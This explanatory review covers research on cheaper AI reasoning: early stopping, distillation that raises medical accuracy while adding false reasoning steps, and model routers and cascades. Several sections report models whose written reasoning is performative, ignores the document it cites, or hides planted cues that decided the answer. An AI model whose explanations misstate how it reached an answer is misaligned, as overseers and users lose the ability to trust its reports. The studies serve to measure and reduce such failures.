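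A careful reader can see some signs of early stopping in the written reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues had another model score how well the shortened reasoning supported the answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Even when the answer was right, early stopping lowered the average score in 63 of 64 comparisons. For example, with DEER, gpt-oss-20b's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 85.2 to 66.3. In nearly half of the earliest stops, Qwen3.5-4B's final answer also contained signs that it was still reasoning, such as "wait" or "hmm."

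Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure how complete the reasoning is, not whether it is faithful. Stopping early might improve faithfulness if the model settled on its answer long before it finished writing. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used a small classifier to read a model's answer from its internal activity. In one example, the model was confident from the first step but still wrote that it needed to "recall the term." Stopping when the classifier was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens on a broad knowledge test and kept 97% of the original performance. Much of the removed text may have only looked like deliberation, but nobody has tested whether the shorter reasoning is a better guide to how the model reached its answer.

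## A distilled medical model with better answers and worse steps

Distillation saves money by replacing a large model with a small one trained on text the large one wrote, whereas token limits and stopping rules save money by making a model write less. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, found that after this training, a small model answered more medical exam questions correctly, but a larger share of the steps in its written reasoning were false.

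### Learning from 20,000 worked solutions

The student was Qwen3-8B and the teacher was DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model. The teacher worked through 10,178 training questions from MedQA, and the researchers kept two solutions per question that reached the correct answer, 20,356 in all. If the teacher failed a question five times in a row, they showed it the correct answer and had it write a solution that led to it.

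The student learned to reproduce these solutions token by token, in three passes that took seven to eight hours. This kind of training makes the student more likely to write what the teacher wrote, whether or not it knows the facts involved.

The researchers then gave the student 1,273 new questions, had it answer each one 64 times and counted the most common answer. Accuracy by this majority vote was 74.7% before the training and 84.1% after it. The student's confidence also became a better guide to its answers. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.096 to 0.034. (A model that is 80% confident in a group of answers and gets 70% of them right has a gap of 0.10 for that group.)

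About half of the gain in accuracy depends on the vote. A single answer was right 71.4% of the time before training and 76.2% after, a gain of about 5 points, compared with about 9 with the vote. Generating 64 answers also takes about 64 times as many output tokens as generating one, so a company that distills a model to save money is unlikely to run it this way.

### Checking one step at a time

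For the audit, Jiang, Peng and colleagues took the first of the 64 solutions to each question and split it into steps, at numbered points or paragraph breaks. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, acted as the judge. It saw the question, the four options, the answer key and one step on its own, and labeled the step correct, wrong or uncertain. Its instructions were to ignore how confident or cautious the step sounded and consider only whether the medical claim was false. The step error rate leaves out the uncertain steps:

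step error rate = wrong steps / (wrong steps + correct steps)

For the distilled student, this is 4,113 / (4,113 + 4,058), or 50.3%.

| Model | Correct steps | Wrong steps | Uncertain steps | Step error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 7,081 | 3,117 | 997 | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 4,058 | 4,113 | 791 | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek teacher | 5,700 | 1,194 | 301 | 17.3% |

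After training, the student wrote fewer steps per solution, about 7 instead of 9, but made more errors in total. The average solution went from 5.6 correct steps and 2.4 wrong ones to 3.2 of each.

These rates pool the steps from all questions, so questions with longer solutions count for more. When the researchers compared the two error rates on each question and averaged the differences, the increase was 16.1 percentage points (confidence interval 14.5 to 17.7).

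Two clinicians independently checked 450 of the steps, 150 from each model, without knowing which model had written a step or how the judge had labeled it. When the sample was weighted to match the full set, their labels gave increases of 13.0 and 12.9 points. Both also found the fewest errors in the teacher's steps. The clinicians agreed with each other on 81.6% of the steps, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. Most of the errors they found were medically false or clinically critical claims. One clinician put 48 of the distilled student's 53 errors in that category, and the other put 54 of 56 there.

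### Right answers with false explanations

One question was about concentration in the kidney. The student model chose the right option both before and after distillation, but it misstated the physiology only after distillation.

In an invented example, a multiple-choice question asks where in the kidney the hormone vasopressin acts when a dehydrated person produces concentrated urine. The correct answer is the collecting duct, where vasopressin makes the wall let water through, so water leaves the urine and returns to the body. A model could wrongly write that the hormone seals the duct against water and still choose the correct answer, because the options name only parts of the kidney.

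False steps were common even when the answer was right. On the 784 questions where the audited solution reached the right answer both before and after training, the step error rate rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. The average increase per question was 12.1 points. Developers often build training data by keeping a model's solutions when the final answer is right, as the researchers did with the teacher's. Doing this with the distilled student's solutions would pass many of its false steps on to the next model.

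Others have found a similar gap between answers and explanations in medicine. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the quality of models' medical reasoning doesn't consistently match their multiple-choice accuracy. According to the survey *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a model that diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis with 95% accuracy made at least one clinical error in about 68% of its written explanations. That share counts explanations rather than steps, so it isn't comparable to a step error rate. If an explanation had seven steps and each had a 15% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would already be

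1 − 0.85⁷ ≈ 68%

### Could the judge have caused the result?

The judge might have been harder on the distilled student because of its style. The distilled student wrote more flowing prose, which can sound more confident, while the original student wrote more numbered outlines. Jiang, Peng and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite the original's steps as prose and the distilled student's as outlines. Where the rewriting preserved the content, the error rates were 26.1% for the original and 47.7% for the distilled student, so the difference in style did not explain the gap.

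The way the researchers divided the text did not explain the increase either. When they used the same rule to divide both models' solutions into groups of sentences, the increase was 13.4 points per question.

The answer key could also have biased the results, because a judge given the correct diagnosis might mark a reasonable alternative as false. With the key hidden and the judge instructed not to penalize a step for considering an alternative, the rates were 28.8% and 46.2%.

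The rate of false steps also rose with other judges, but not by the same amount. It went from 9.7% to 17.3% with GLM-4-32B and from 18.2% to 26.0% with Hunyuan-A13B. Both gave no verdict on more than half of the steps. If all of those steps were correct, the increases would be only 1.6 and 0.25 points, so these two judges add little evidence. The rates also vary too widely across judges to conclude that half of what the distilled student writes is false. The evidence that the share of false steps rose is much stronger, and the clinicians' 13-point increase is probably the best estimate of how much.

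When a weaker teacher, Qwen3-14B, wrote the training solutions, the student's step error rate was 41.1% under the main judge, still well above the original 30.6%. A bad teacher can't explain the increase, since the student of the better teacher made more errors.

Another possible cause was the solutions that the teacher wrote after seeing the answer, since it may have steered them toward that answer. But these 870 solutions made up only about 4% of the training data, so they are unlikely to account for most of the rise. The researchers trained one control student without them.

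### Other students and other subjects

The table shows results for five students on samples of 500 MedQA questions, with accuracy based on one solution per question.

| Student | Accuracy, before / after | Step error rate, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.6% / 74.4% | 29.7% / 49.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6% / 80.8% | 31.5% / 37.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.8% / 84.2% | 22.8% / 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% / 73.6% | 31.2% / 45.5% |
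| Mistral-7B | 48.6% / 67.6% | 56.5% / 49.1% |

The larger Qwen students also lost factual quality, but less than the 8-billion-parameter one. Jiang, Peng and colleagues trained each student only once, so some differences between the students may be due to chance.

Mistral-7B is the exception. It began with the lowest accuracy and the most errors, and training appeared to improve both. The improvement in its steps is uncertain, however, because the judge was unsure about 14.9% of the distilled version's steps and almost none of the original's. If all the uncertain steps were wrong, the distilled version's error rate would be

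(0.851 × 49.1%) + 14.9% ≈ 56.7%

which is no better than before.

There is separate evidence that training on medical solutions can make a weak model's reasoning more factual. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model not yet taught to follow instructions, and compared its reasoning steps with medical textbooks. The share of steps that agreed with the textbooks rose from 49.7% to 63.4%, but each step did less to raise the probability of the right answer. A model with little usable medical knowledge may have more to gain from a teacher's facts than one that already answers most questions correctly.

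Accuracy did not improve on every medical test. On MedMCQA, another set of medical exam questions, the distilled Qwen3-8B scored 59.4%, compared with 59.6% for the original, and its step error rate was 49.5%, compared with 32.2%. On the longer patient cases of MedBullets, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.4%, but the steps got worse. A developer who tested the model only on questions like those it trained on would overestimate its improvement.

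The researchers also trained separate students outside medicine. On ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, accuracy rose from 92.6% to 94.6% and the step error rate fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy hardly changed, from 92.4% to 92.6%, but the step error rate rose from 6.7% to 11.3%.

The researchers don't count the mathematics result as a case of the same problem, because the teacher's own steps, at 8.8%, were worse than the original student's. That is a fair reason, but the distilled student made more errors than both its teacher and the original student, so imitation may do some harm in mathematics too, though much less than in medicine.

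### How the answer can improve without the facts

On a multiple-choice question with four options, a small change in a model's answers can turn a wrong majority vote into a right one. Suppose a model answers a question 64 times and chooses a wrong option 30 times, the right one 26 times and the other two 8 times in total. If training moves five of those answers from the wrong option to the right one, the right one wins by 31 to 25, but the chance that any single answer is right rises only from 41% to 48%.

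Most of the gain came from questions like this. Training turned 159 wrong majority votes into right ones and 40 right votes into wrong ones. In 123 of the 159, the right option had received the second most votes before training. Only seven were questions the original student had never answered correctly in 64 attempts. The student mainly got better at choosing among answers it was already producing, which doesn't require many new facts.

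An explanation contains many claims about symptoms, causes and tests, and checking the final answer verifies few of them. Jiang, Peng and colleagues propose that the student model learns to choose better answers and write like an expert, but lacks the knowledge to get each claim right. For example, the teacher model has learned which tests rule out a certain disease, so it can correctly write that a normal result does. The student learns that experts rule out diseases at this point in an explanation, but may name the wrong test.

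This would explain why the problem is worst in medicine. In arithmetic, a false step usually leads to a wrong total, and a school science question may need only one or two facts that lead directly to the answer. But the explanation came after the results, and the tasks differ in other ways, including how much room the student had to improve. The researchers acknowledge they have not identified the full cause.

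*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) provides some support by testing facts and skills separately. The facts were random tables that assigned a digit to each pair of digits, so a student model could only memorize them. The skill was combining lookups from such tables in branching calculations. Students distilled from a teacher with the skill solved 79.1% of calculations with a structure new to them. Students distilled from a teacher that had learned new tables correctly answered only 13.1% of simple questions about those tables, and almost none that required several of the new facts in a row.

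The parallel is only partial. Tang and Yang had the student write the text and used the teacher to correct its choice of each token, whereas the medical model copied finished solutions. When they made the training objective closer to copying, students learned many more of the facts. Their experiment shows that a student can acquire a way of reasoning without the facts, but not that the medical model did.

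Other work describes similar failures. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before an unsuccessful distillation and wrongly after it. Some students wrote fluent text with false facts, most often on questions that required recalling knowledge. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that distillation by itself made models state more falsehoods in answers to factual questions. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026), distilled students reproduced the length of their teacher's reasoning but not its judgment about when a problem needs long reasoning.

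### What a false step does to a reader

The audit measured factual errors, not faithfulness. If the student model relied on the false claim that vasopressin seals the duct to choose its answer, a step stating that claim would be a faithful account of how it chose. The results therefore don't show that distillation made the reasoning less faithful.

A false step misleads the reader whether or not it faithfully reflects the model's reasoning. A doctor may remember a false rule about which test excludes a disease and apply it to the next patient. When the model's answer is right, the doctor has no reason to look for the error and may even take the answer as confirmation of the rule.

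Experts don't necessarily react to such errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some also saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with a step-by-step explanation. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, these radiologists gave the same diagnosis 94.0% of the time if the explanation contained errors and 90.8% if it didn't.

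Some of them may have noticed the errors and accepted the diagnosis anyway, which would be sensible. The explanations also helped overall, since this group was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than radiologists without AI help. But a hospital couldn't rely on doctors rejecting the model's advice as a sign that its explanations had become less accurate.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues had 800 participants each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text, then asked whether it contained an error. Participants reported an error in 66% of explanations with an invented detail, 39% of those that left out an important step, and 16% of those with no error. Confident wording made them less likely to report one. Participants could check an invented detail against the picture, but a reader who doesn't know the medicine can't tell a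 false claim about a disease from a true one.

It is less clear that written reasoning makes people accept wrong answers. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), high school graduates judged AI answers to hard science and mathematics problems, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw the full reasoning accepted 76% of the right answers, compared with 61% for those who saw only the answer. The accuracy figures imply that they accepted about 55% of the wrong answers, compared with 53%. The study concludes that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but in these figures nearly all of the increase in acceptance was for right answers. People who accept a right answer may still believe a false explanation of it.

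### Imitation rather than haste

The student model is not much like a hurried doctor, because its answers became more accurate and the experiment did not cut its resources. Qwen3-8B costs the same per token before and after distillation, so comparing the two versions isolates the effect of the training. Using the student saves money only when it replaces the larger teacher, whose step error rate was about a third of the student's. But the teacher also knows more, so comparing the student with the teacher can't show the effect of reducing computation alone.

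The added errors also do not look like premature closure, which would have made the distilled student commit to its answers sooner and correct itself less often than the original. Jiang, Peng and colleagues stopped each solution after every step and measured the probability of the answer the model would eventually give. Before any reasoning, this probability was 0.75 for the original student and 0.64 for the distilled one. The distilled student also settled on its answer slightly later, after an average of 1.69 steps instead of 1.35, and went back to correct itself a little more often.

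The error rate rose most in steps that proposed or compared diagnoses, from 31.1% to 61.8%. This might suggest that the model settles on a diagnosis too early, since doctors who do so neglect those steps. But when the judge could not see the answer key, the rates were 33.2% and 43.3%, and the increase was no longer statistically significant. The judge had probably marked some reasonable alternatives as false because they did not match the answer key.

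The model's use of cautious words such as "may" and "likely" hardly changed, with the rate rising from 0.40 to 0.42. In both versions, a step with such a word was about 24 points more likely to be wrong than one without. Readers can therefore still use these words to find the weaker steps within a solution, but not to tell that the whole solution has become less reliable. Better calibration could add to the problem, because users who learn that the model's confidence in its answers is well founded may also trust its explanations.

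A developer can find the problem by checking the steps as well as the answers. The researchers recommend a small audit of this kind for any distilled medical model whose reasoning users will see. The clinicians detected the difference by checking only 450 steps, which is little work compared with writing 20,000 solutions.

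## Whether distilled models use the reasoning they write

Most of the evidence suggests that distilled models usually need the reasoning they write to reach their answers, and are not just imitating how their teachers write. The medical student model, for example, settled on its answers slightly later after distillation than before. But a model that needs its reasoning can still leave out what influenced it, or disregard the document it is supposed to be using. Some distillation methods make these problems worse.

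### Comparing answers before and after reasoning

The basic test is to make a model answer a question immediately, then let it reason and answer again. If the answer stays the same, the model may have only used the reasoning to justify a choice it had already made. If the answer often changes, the reasoning probably influences it.

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They gave eight open models nine sets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from common sense to graduate-level science. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed their first answer in 65% of cases. The rate was 25% for three ordinary chat models and 24% for two models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

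This is evidence against the view that distillation produces models that don't use the reasoning they write, but the 65% should be interpreted carefully. The table shows accuracy on common-sense questions and two parts of the American law school entrance exam, before and after reasoning.

| Model | Common sense | Exam, logic | Exam, reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 87% / 86% | 34% / 36% | 87% / 82% |
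| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 84% / 87% | 40% / 93% | 85% / 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 32B | 19% / 86% | 37% / 80% | 86% / 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | 20% / 66% | 23% / 51% | 17% / 62% |

The common-sense questions have five options, so both students were only guessing before they reasoned. A model that picks its first answer at random from five options will change it 80% of the time, because the guess matches the final answer only one time in five. With four options, the figure is 75%. Much of the 65% may therefore come from students whose first answers were guesses.

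The larger student has the same architecture as Qwen2.5-32B, which answered 87% of the common-sense questions correctly without reasoning. The student probably had the knowledge too, but had lost the ability to use it without writing out its reasoning first. The reasoning rarely changed an answer the student had already formed, but the student could barely answer these questions without it.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. It stayed mostly flat in the chat models but rose in the distilled models, often sharply at the last step. They take this to mean that the distilled models needed the whole chain. The rise could also mean that the last step states the answer and the model copies it.

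### When the answer forms inside the model

A model may need its first few reasoning steps to find an answer, then keep writing as if it were still undecided. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in nine models, including Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and models of the same sizes and architecture distilled from DeepSeek-R1. After each step, they estimated from the model's internal state whether it had reached the correct answer, and checked whether the text had stated it.

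The alignment score is the share of steps on which the internal state and the text match. Suppose the answer to a ten-step solution forms internally at step 3 but first appears in the text at step 8. The internal state and the text differ on steps 3 to 7, so the alignment score is 50%.

Average alignment was 61.9%. In 58% of the detected mismatches, the internal answer had stopped changing while the text continued. Replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy, which suggests that much of the text isn't needed to reach the answer. However, this was true of models in general, not just distilled ones.

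Distillation had no consistent effect on alignment. Alignment went from 72.4% to 71.9% at 7 billion parameters, from 50.1% to 55.7% at 14 billion, and from 66.3% to 55.7% at 32 billion. Nearly all of the drop at 32 billion came from a single benchmark. Without that benchmark, the difference was 1.2 points.

The kind of mismatch did change in the largest pair. Steps written after the answer had settled fell from 57.6% of mismatches to 37.4%, while what Li and colleagues call contradictory states rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. This second category covers any confident disagreement about whether the answer has arrived, not only cases where the model thought one thing and wrote another, as the name might suggest. It also overlapped heavily with the category for answers that form early (a correlation of 0.94), so in many of these cases the text may just have lagged behind the model's answer.

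### Right answers that ignore the document

Tang and Yang's experiment used on-policy distillation, in which the teacher corrects the student's own writing token by token. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the same method to train a Qwen3 student with 4 billion parameters to answer questions about scientific papers. They then changed one fact in each paper so that the paper supported a different answer.

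Suppose a paper describes a system that translates from German, and the question asks for the source language. The researchers change German to Finnish throughout the paper. If a student model answers "German" both times, it got the original question right, but its answer didn't depend on the paper. Xu and colleagues call this evidence bypass, and measure it as the share of originally correct answers that the student keeps after the change.

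To reduce bypass, they also trained a student on pairs of documents that supported different answers to the same question, and rewarded it for preferring the answer each document supported.

| Measure | Before distillation | Standard distillation | Paired documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original paper | 49.0% | 52.4% | 51.9% |
| Accuracy, edited paper | 44.5% | 39.2% | 42.7% |
| Evidence bypass | 20.1% | 35.8% | 25.9% |
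| Declined to answer when the evidence was deleted | 22.0% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Claims that the paper supports | 69.8% | 57.0% | 65.4% |

Each bypass rate covers only the questions that the student first got right, so the rates have different denominators. As a share of all questions, right answers that didn't respond to the change rose from 0.201 × 49.0%, or about 10%, to 0.358 × 52.4%, or about 19%. Right answers that did respond, which are the kind a user of such a system wants, fell from about 39% to 34%, a loss hidden by the student's higher overall accuracy.

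Bypass increased most on questions where the student already favored the original answer without seeing the paper. Standard distillation raised bypass by about 5 points in the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest and by about 20 points in the quarter where it was strongest. Training the student to copy the teacher's finished solutions also raised bypass, to 29.6%, so the problem isn't unique to on-policy distillation.

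Distillation does not have to increase bypass. When Xu and colleagues showed the teacher, but not the student, which passage contained the answer, accuracy on the original papers rose to 60.6% and bypass fell to 14.8%, below its level before distillation. Someone has to mark the passages first, which adds to the cost of training.

Evidence bypass is compatible with the finding that students need their reasoning. A student might write "The paper translates from German" and rely on that sentence for its answer, even though the sentence has no basis in the edited paper. The sentence would also misreport where the answer came from if the real source was the student's own expectation.

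Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a similar combination when they planted a cue that suggested an answer. In the smaller students, even reasoning that never mentioned the cue moved the model step by step toward the suggested answer. None of these tests measures whether a student's reasoning helps someone predict its answers in similar cases.

### Training on solutions written with the answer shown

When a teacher keeps failing a problem, developers may show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to that answer, as with some of the medical training solutions. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the student in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*.

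Researchers had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once with the answer hidden and once with it shown. They kept only the correct solutions and trained one copy of the model on each set. Before training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500.

| Measure | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Accuracy on AIME competition problems | 71.7% | 44.4% |
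| Training solutions that state the answer in the first fifth | 26.6% | 47.4% |
| Student's own solutions that do so | 36.5% | 48.7% |
| MATH-500 problems left without a usable answer | 0.4% | 7.4% |

Showing the teacher the answers lowered the student's MATH-500 score by 16.2 points, even though every training solution was correct. A teacher that knows the answer can state it early and then argue for it. A student that learns to write this way doesn't have the answer in advance on a new problem. The student whose teacher saw the answers was trained on shorter solutions than the other student, but it wrote longer ones on the test and more often failed to finish.

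The student's habit of stating answers early is weaker evidence than it looks because its solutions were longer. An answer stated the same number of characters into a longer solution is more likely to fall within the first fifth. On problems that both students and the original model solved, the difference in early answers was 9.4 points when Lee and colleagues looked at the first fifth of each solution, but only 2 to 4 points when they counted characters instead.

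A further experiment gives stronger reason to think that the early answers lowered accuracy. Lee and colleagues took the 438 training solutions that stated the answer early and deleted only the line where it first appeared. A student trained on the edited solutions reached 88.8% accuracy, up from 64.2% with the unedited ones. A student trained on answer-hidden solutions to the same problems reached 94.0%.

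The simplest remedy is to have the teacher generate solutions without seeing the answer, then use the answer only to discard wrong ones. Developers lose the problems that the teacher can't solve, but those may not be worth including. In another test, showing the answer only for problems the model had failed still lowered accuracy by 4.0 points. If a developer has to show the answer, changing the instruction can help. Telling the model to derive the result before stating it brought accuracy back to 90.7%, and presenting the answer as a final check brought it to 93.7%.

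Lee and colleagues found no loss on multiple-choice tests, where a student model only has to choose an option, so a developer who relied on those tests would miss the problem. The reasoning may still suffer. Jiang and colleagues removed the roughly 4% of medical training solutions that were written with the answer shown. This reduced the average rise in the step error rate from 16.0 to 11.8 points, although accuracy did not depend on those solutions.

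### How confident the student sounds

Giving the teacher extra information can also affect the student's confidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied self-distillation, in which one model acts as both teacher and student but only the teacher is given extra information, such as a worked solution. The student learns to express the teacher's certainty without having the information that justifies it.

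On science questions, Qwen3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.97 with one such method, while its accuracy rose from 31.0% to 49.1%. The gap between confidence and accuracy therefore shrank from 59 to 48 points. It also shrank in the other seven comparisons, across two models, two tasks and two methods, so Zhang and colleagues' own figures don't support their conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse. The student was still far too confident, and a stated confidence of about 97% on nearly every answer gives users little help in finding its mistakes.

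Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the confidence stated in the training text with the share of the student's own attempts that succeeded. If the student solved a problem in three of eight attempts, it learned to state a confidence of 0.375. The student remained as accurate as before, but its average confidence fell too far, to 0.38, about 12 points below its accuracy.

Confidence also shows in wording, since "this must be" sounds surer than "perhaps." Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared how decisive each step sounded with an estimate of the model's internal confidence:

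match = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

A step with a decisiveness of 0.9 and an internal confidence of 0.6 scores 0.7. By this measure, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was more faithful than DeepSeek-R1 itself on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test in many subjects, scoring 0.785 against 0.736. On another set of graduate-level questions, the distilled model scored 0.766 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.769.

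The student's wording matched its internal confidence but could still mislead readers, because that confidence was a poor guide to how often it was wrong. It answered only 6.3% of the Humanity's Last Exam questions correctly, yet its average decisiveness was 0.68. The comparison with the teacher used only one of the study's three estimates of internal confidence, which often disagreed about the same reasoning.

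Two other models gave the opposite result. A Llama model's score on the graduate-level questions fell from 0.797 to 0.602 after training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and a Qwen2.5 model's fell from 0.854 to 0.682. Both wrote more hesitations and self-corrections, but their internal confidence stayed high, so they seem to have copied only the wording of doubt.

The starting models may explain the difference. Llama and Qwen2.5 were chat models whose decisive style already matched their confidence fairly well. The student that improved shares its base with Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model that Gani and colleagues found much less decisive than its internal confidence warranted.

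### Distillation or small size?

Distilled models are usually small, so some of these effects might come from their size. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, Xin (2026) tested 25 open models on a task where every correct step is known. The model tracks four letters in four boxes while pairs of boxes swap contents. If the order is ABCD, swapping the first two gives BACD, and then swapping the second and third gives BCAD. Xin replaced a step in the model's reasoning with a wrong one, such as CABD instead of BACD. A model that relied on the written steps would apply the next swap to CABD and get CBAD.

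The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the false step 16% to 18% of the time, while those with 14 billion followed it 97% to 100% of the time. Reliance was closely correlated with how well a model could do the task (0.99). Among capable models, though, it still rose with size when Xin counted only cases where the model's own steps had been correct. Training after the initial stage made almost no difference in models with 4 billion parameters or more, but Xin did not separate distillation from other kinds of later training.

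These models can't do this task without writing the steps down. On questions that mostly require recall, size has the opposite effect. *Reasoning Theater* compared DeepSeek-R1 with its students on a broad knowledge test and found that the answer was usually present earlier in the internal state of larger models. The smaller students' text was closer to their internal state, apparently because they still had to work out the answer. But DeepSeek-R1 differs from its students in both size and training, and the students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters behaved much alike.

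Lewis-Lim and colleagues used two cues that allow a cleaner comparison. One was a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option, and the other was an answer key hidden in the question's formatting. The table shows how often the reasoning included a statement that the cue had decided the answer, adjusted for chance. The first figure in each pair is for common-sense questions and the second for graduate-level science.

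| Model | Professor's opinion | Hidden answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, chat | 0.04 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 7B | 0.42 / 0.46 | 0.02 / 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 0.02 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.01 |
| DeepSeek-R1 student, 32B | 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.41 / 0.17 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning | 0.42 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.33 |

The distilled models of both sizes disclosed the professor's influence at similar rates, and far more often than the chat models did. Only the larger one disclosed using the hidden key, and it did so less often than QwQ-32B. Learning from a reasoning model therefore seems to help disclosure, while small size can limit it. Across 12 open reasoning models, however, *Lie to Me* found that training method and model family predicted disclosure better than the number of parameters, according to Xin's summary.

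### Old preferences and missing warnings

None of these experiments shows errors rising because a model had fewer tokens for reasoning. Most students became more accurate, and those that learned from solutions written with the answer already shown got worse because of their training data. Cutting reasoning could still harm a distilled model more than usual. On common-sense questions, the 32-billion-parameter student's accuracy fell to chance without its reasoning, while the chat model of the same size lost no accuracy. A company that distills a model and also limits its tokens should test the two changes together.

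Evidence bypass comes closer to premature closure, because the added errors lean toward an answer the student already favored. A doctor who expects a flare-up of colitis and overlooks the antibiotic makes a similar mistake. The student, however, had the whole paper in its input and no new limit on its reasoning, so this tendency came from training rather than haste. The student trained on answer-shown solutions also stated an answer early in 74% of its wrong solutions and 45% of its right ones. This may be a sign of premature closure, or hard problems may lead to both long solutions and mistakes.

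Users would get little warning of evidence bypass. The distilled student's accuracy on unedited papers improved, but it was less likely to decline to answer when the evidence was missing, and fewer of its claims were supported by the paper. A company can check for this before deployment by changing a key fact in some of its own documents and seeing whether the student's answers change too.

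## Sending questions to smaller models

A small model saves money only on the questions it answers, and some are too hard for it, so routers and cascades automatically decide which ones go to a larger model. They can save a lot of money with little loss of accuracy, but they also let some of the small model's mistakes through unchecked, and users often can't tell which model answered.

### How routers and cascades work

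A router chooses a model before any of them answers:

1. It reads the question, sometimes along with the earlier conversation.
2. It estimates how well each model would answer and what each would cost.
3. It sends the question to the model with the best balance of the two, and only that model runs.

A cascade decides after the small model has answered:

1. The small model answers the question.
2. The system calculates a confidence score, for instance from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer.
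3. If the score reaches a set threshold, the user gets that answer.
4. If it doesn't, the larger model answers the question instead.

Passing a question up in this way is called escalation. The small model runs every time, so the average cost per question is

cost = small-model cost + escalation rate × large-model cost

If the small model costs 1 per question, the large one costs 20, and the cascade escalates 30% of questions, the average cost per question is 1 + 0.30 × 20 = 7. Using the large model for everything would cost 20, so the cascade saves 65%.

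The formula leaves out the errors that the cascade misses. Suppose the small model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong, and 12 of those are among the 30 that the cascade escalates. The other 8 wrong answers go to users unchecked. Even if the large model answers all 30 correctly, the system's accuracy is 92%. The company's bill shows the 30 escalations, but the company won't find the 8 errors unless someone grades a sample of the answers that the cascade did not escalate.

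### The GPT-5 router

OpenAI deployed a router to a very large number of users when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of models, with a router that switched to deeper reasoning when needed. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, the router considered the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it required, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this."

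The day after GPT-5 launched, Sam Altman wrote that the switching system had broken for part of launch day, which made the model seem "way dumber." According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*, users found the router opaque and unreliable, and some suspected that it sent costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI had also retired several older models on launch day. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, called the loss of GPT-4o the biggest complaint. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back and let users choose between automatic routing, a fast mode and a thinking mode.

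OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how often the router sent hard questions to the fast model, so outsiders can't judge how well the router normally performed. Its breakdown on launch day doesn't show that it chose badly when it was working.

OpenAI has since removed most of the automatic switching, as OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for Free and Go, the cheapest subscription |
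| August 6, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna becomes the default for Free and Go, with a Think button to follow |
| September 14, 2026 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for Plus and Pro, except for safety |
| October 7, 2026 | GPT-6 Sol arrives for paid plans and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go |

OpenAI said it made the December change to maximize choice. The change may also have saved money, because the router had been sending some free users' questions to a more expensive reasoning model. Free users could still select reasoning themselves, but they now had to recognize which questions needed it.

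Paid users kept automatic switching for longer. According to TechRadar, it was on by default and they could turn it off. Since September, the fast Instant setting on Plus and Pro has not switched to a higher thinking level for complex questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* adds that asking ChatGPT to "think harder" doesn't change the level either. Business customers still have a setting for automatic extra thinking.

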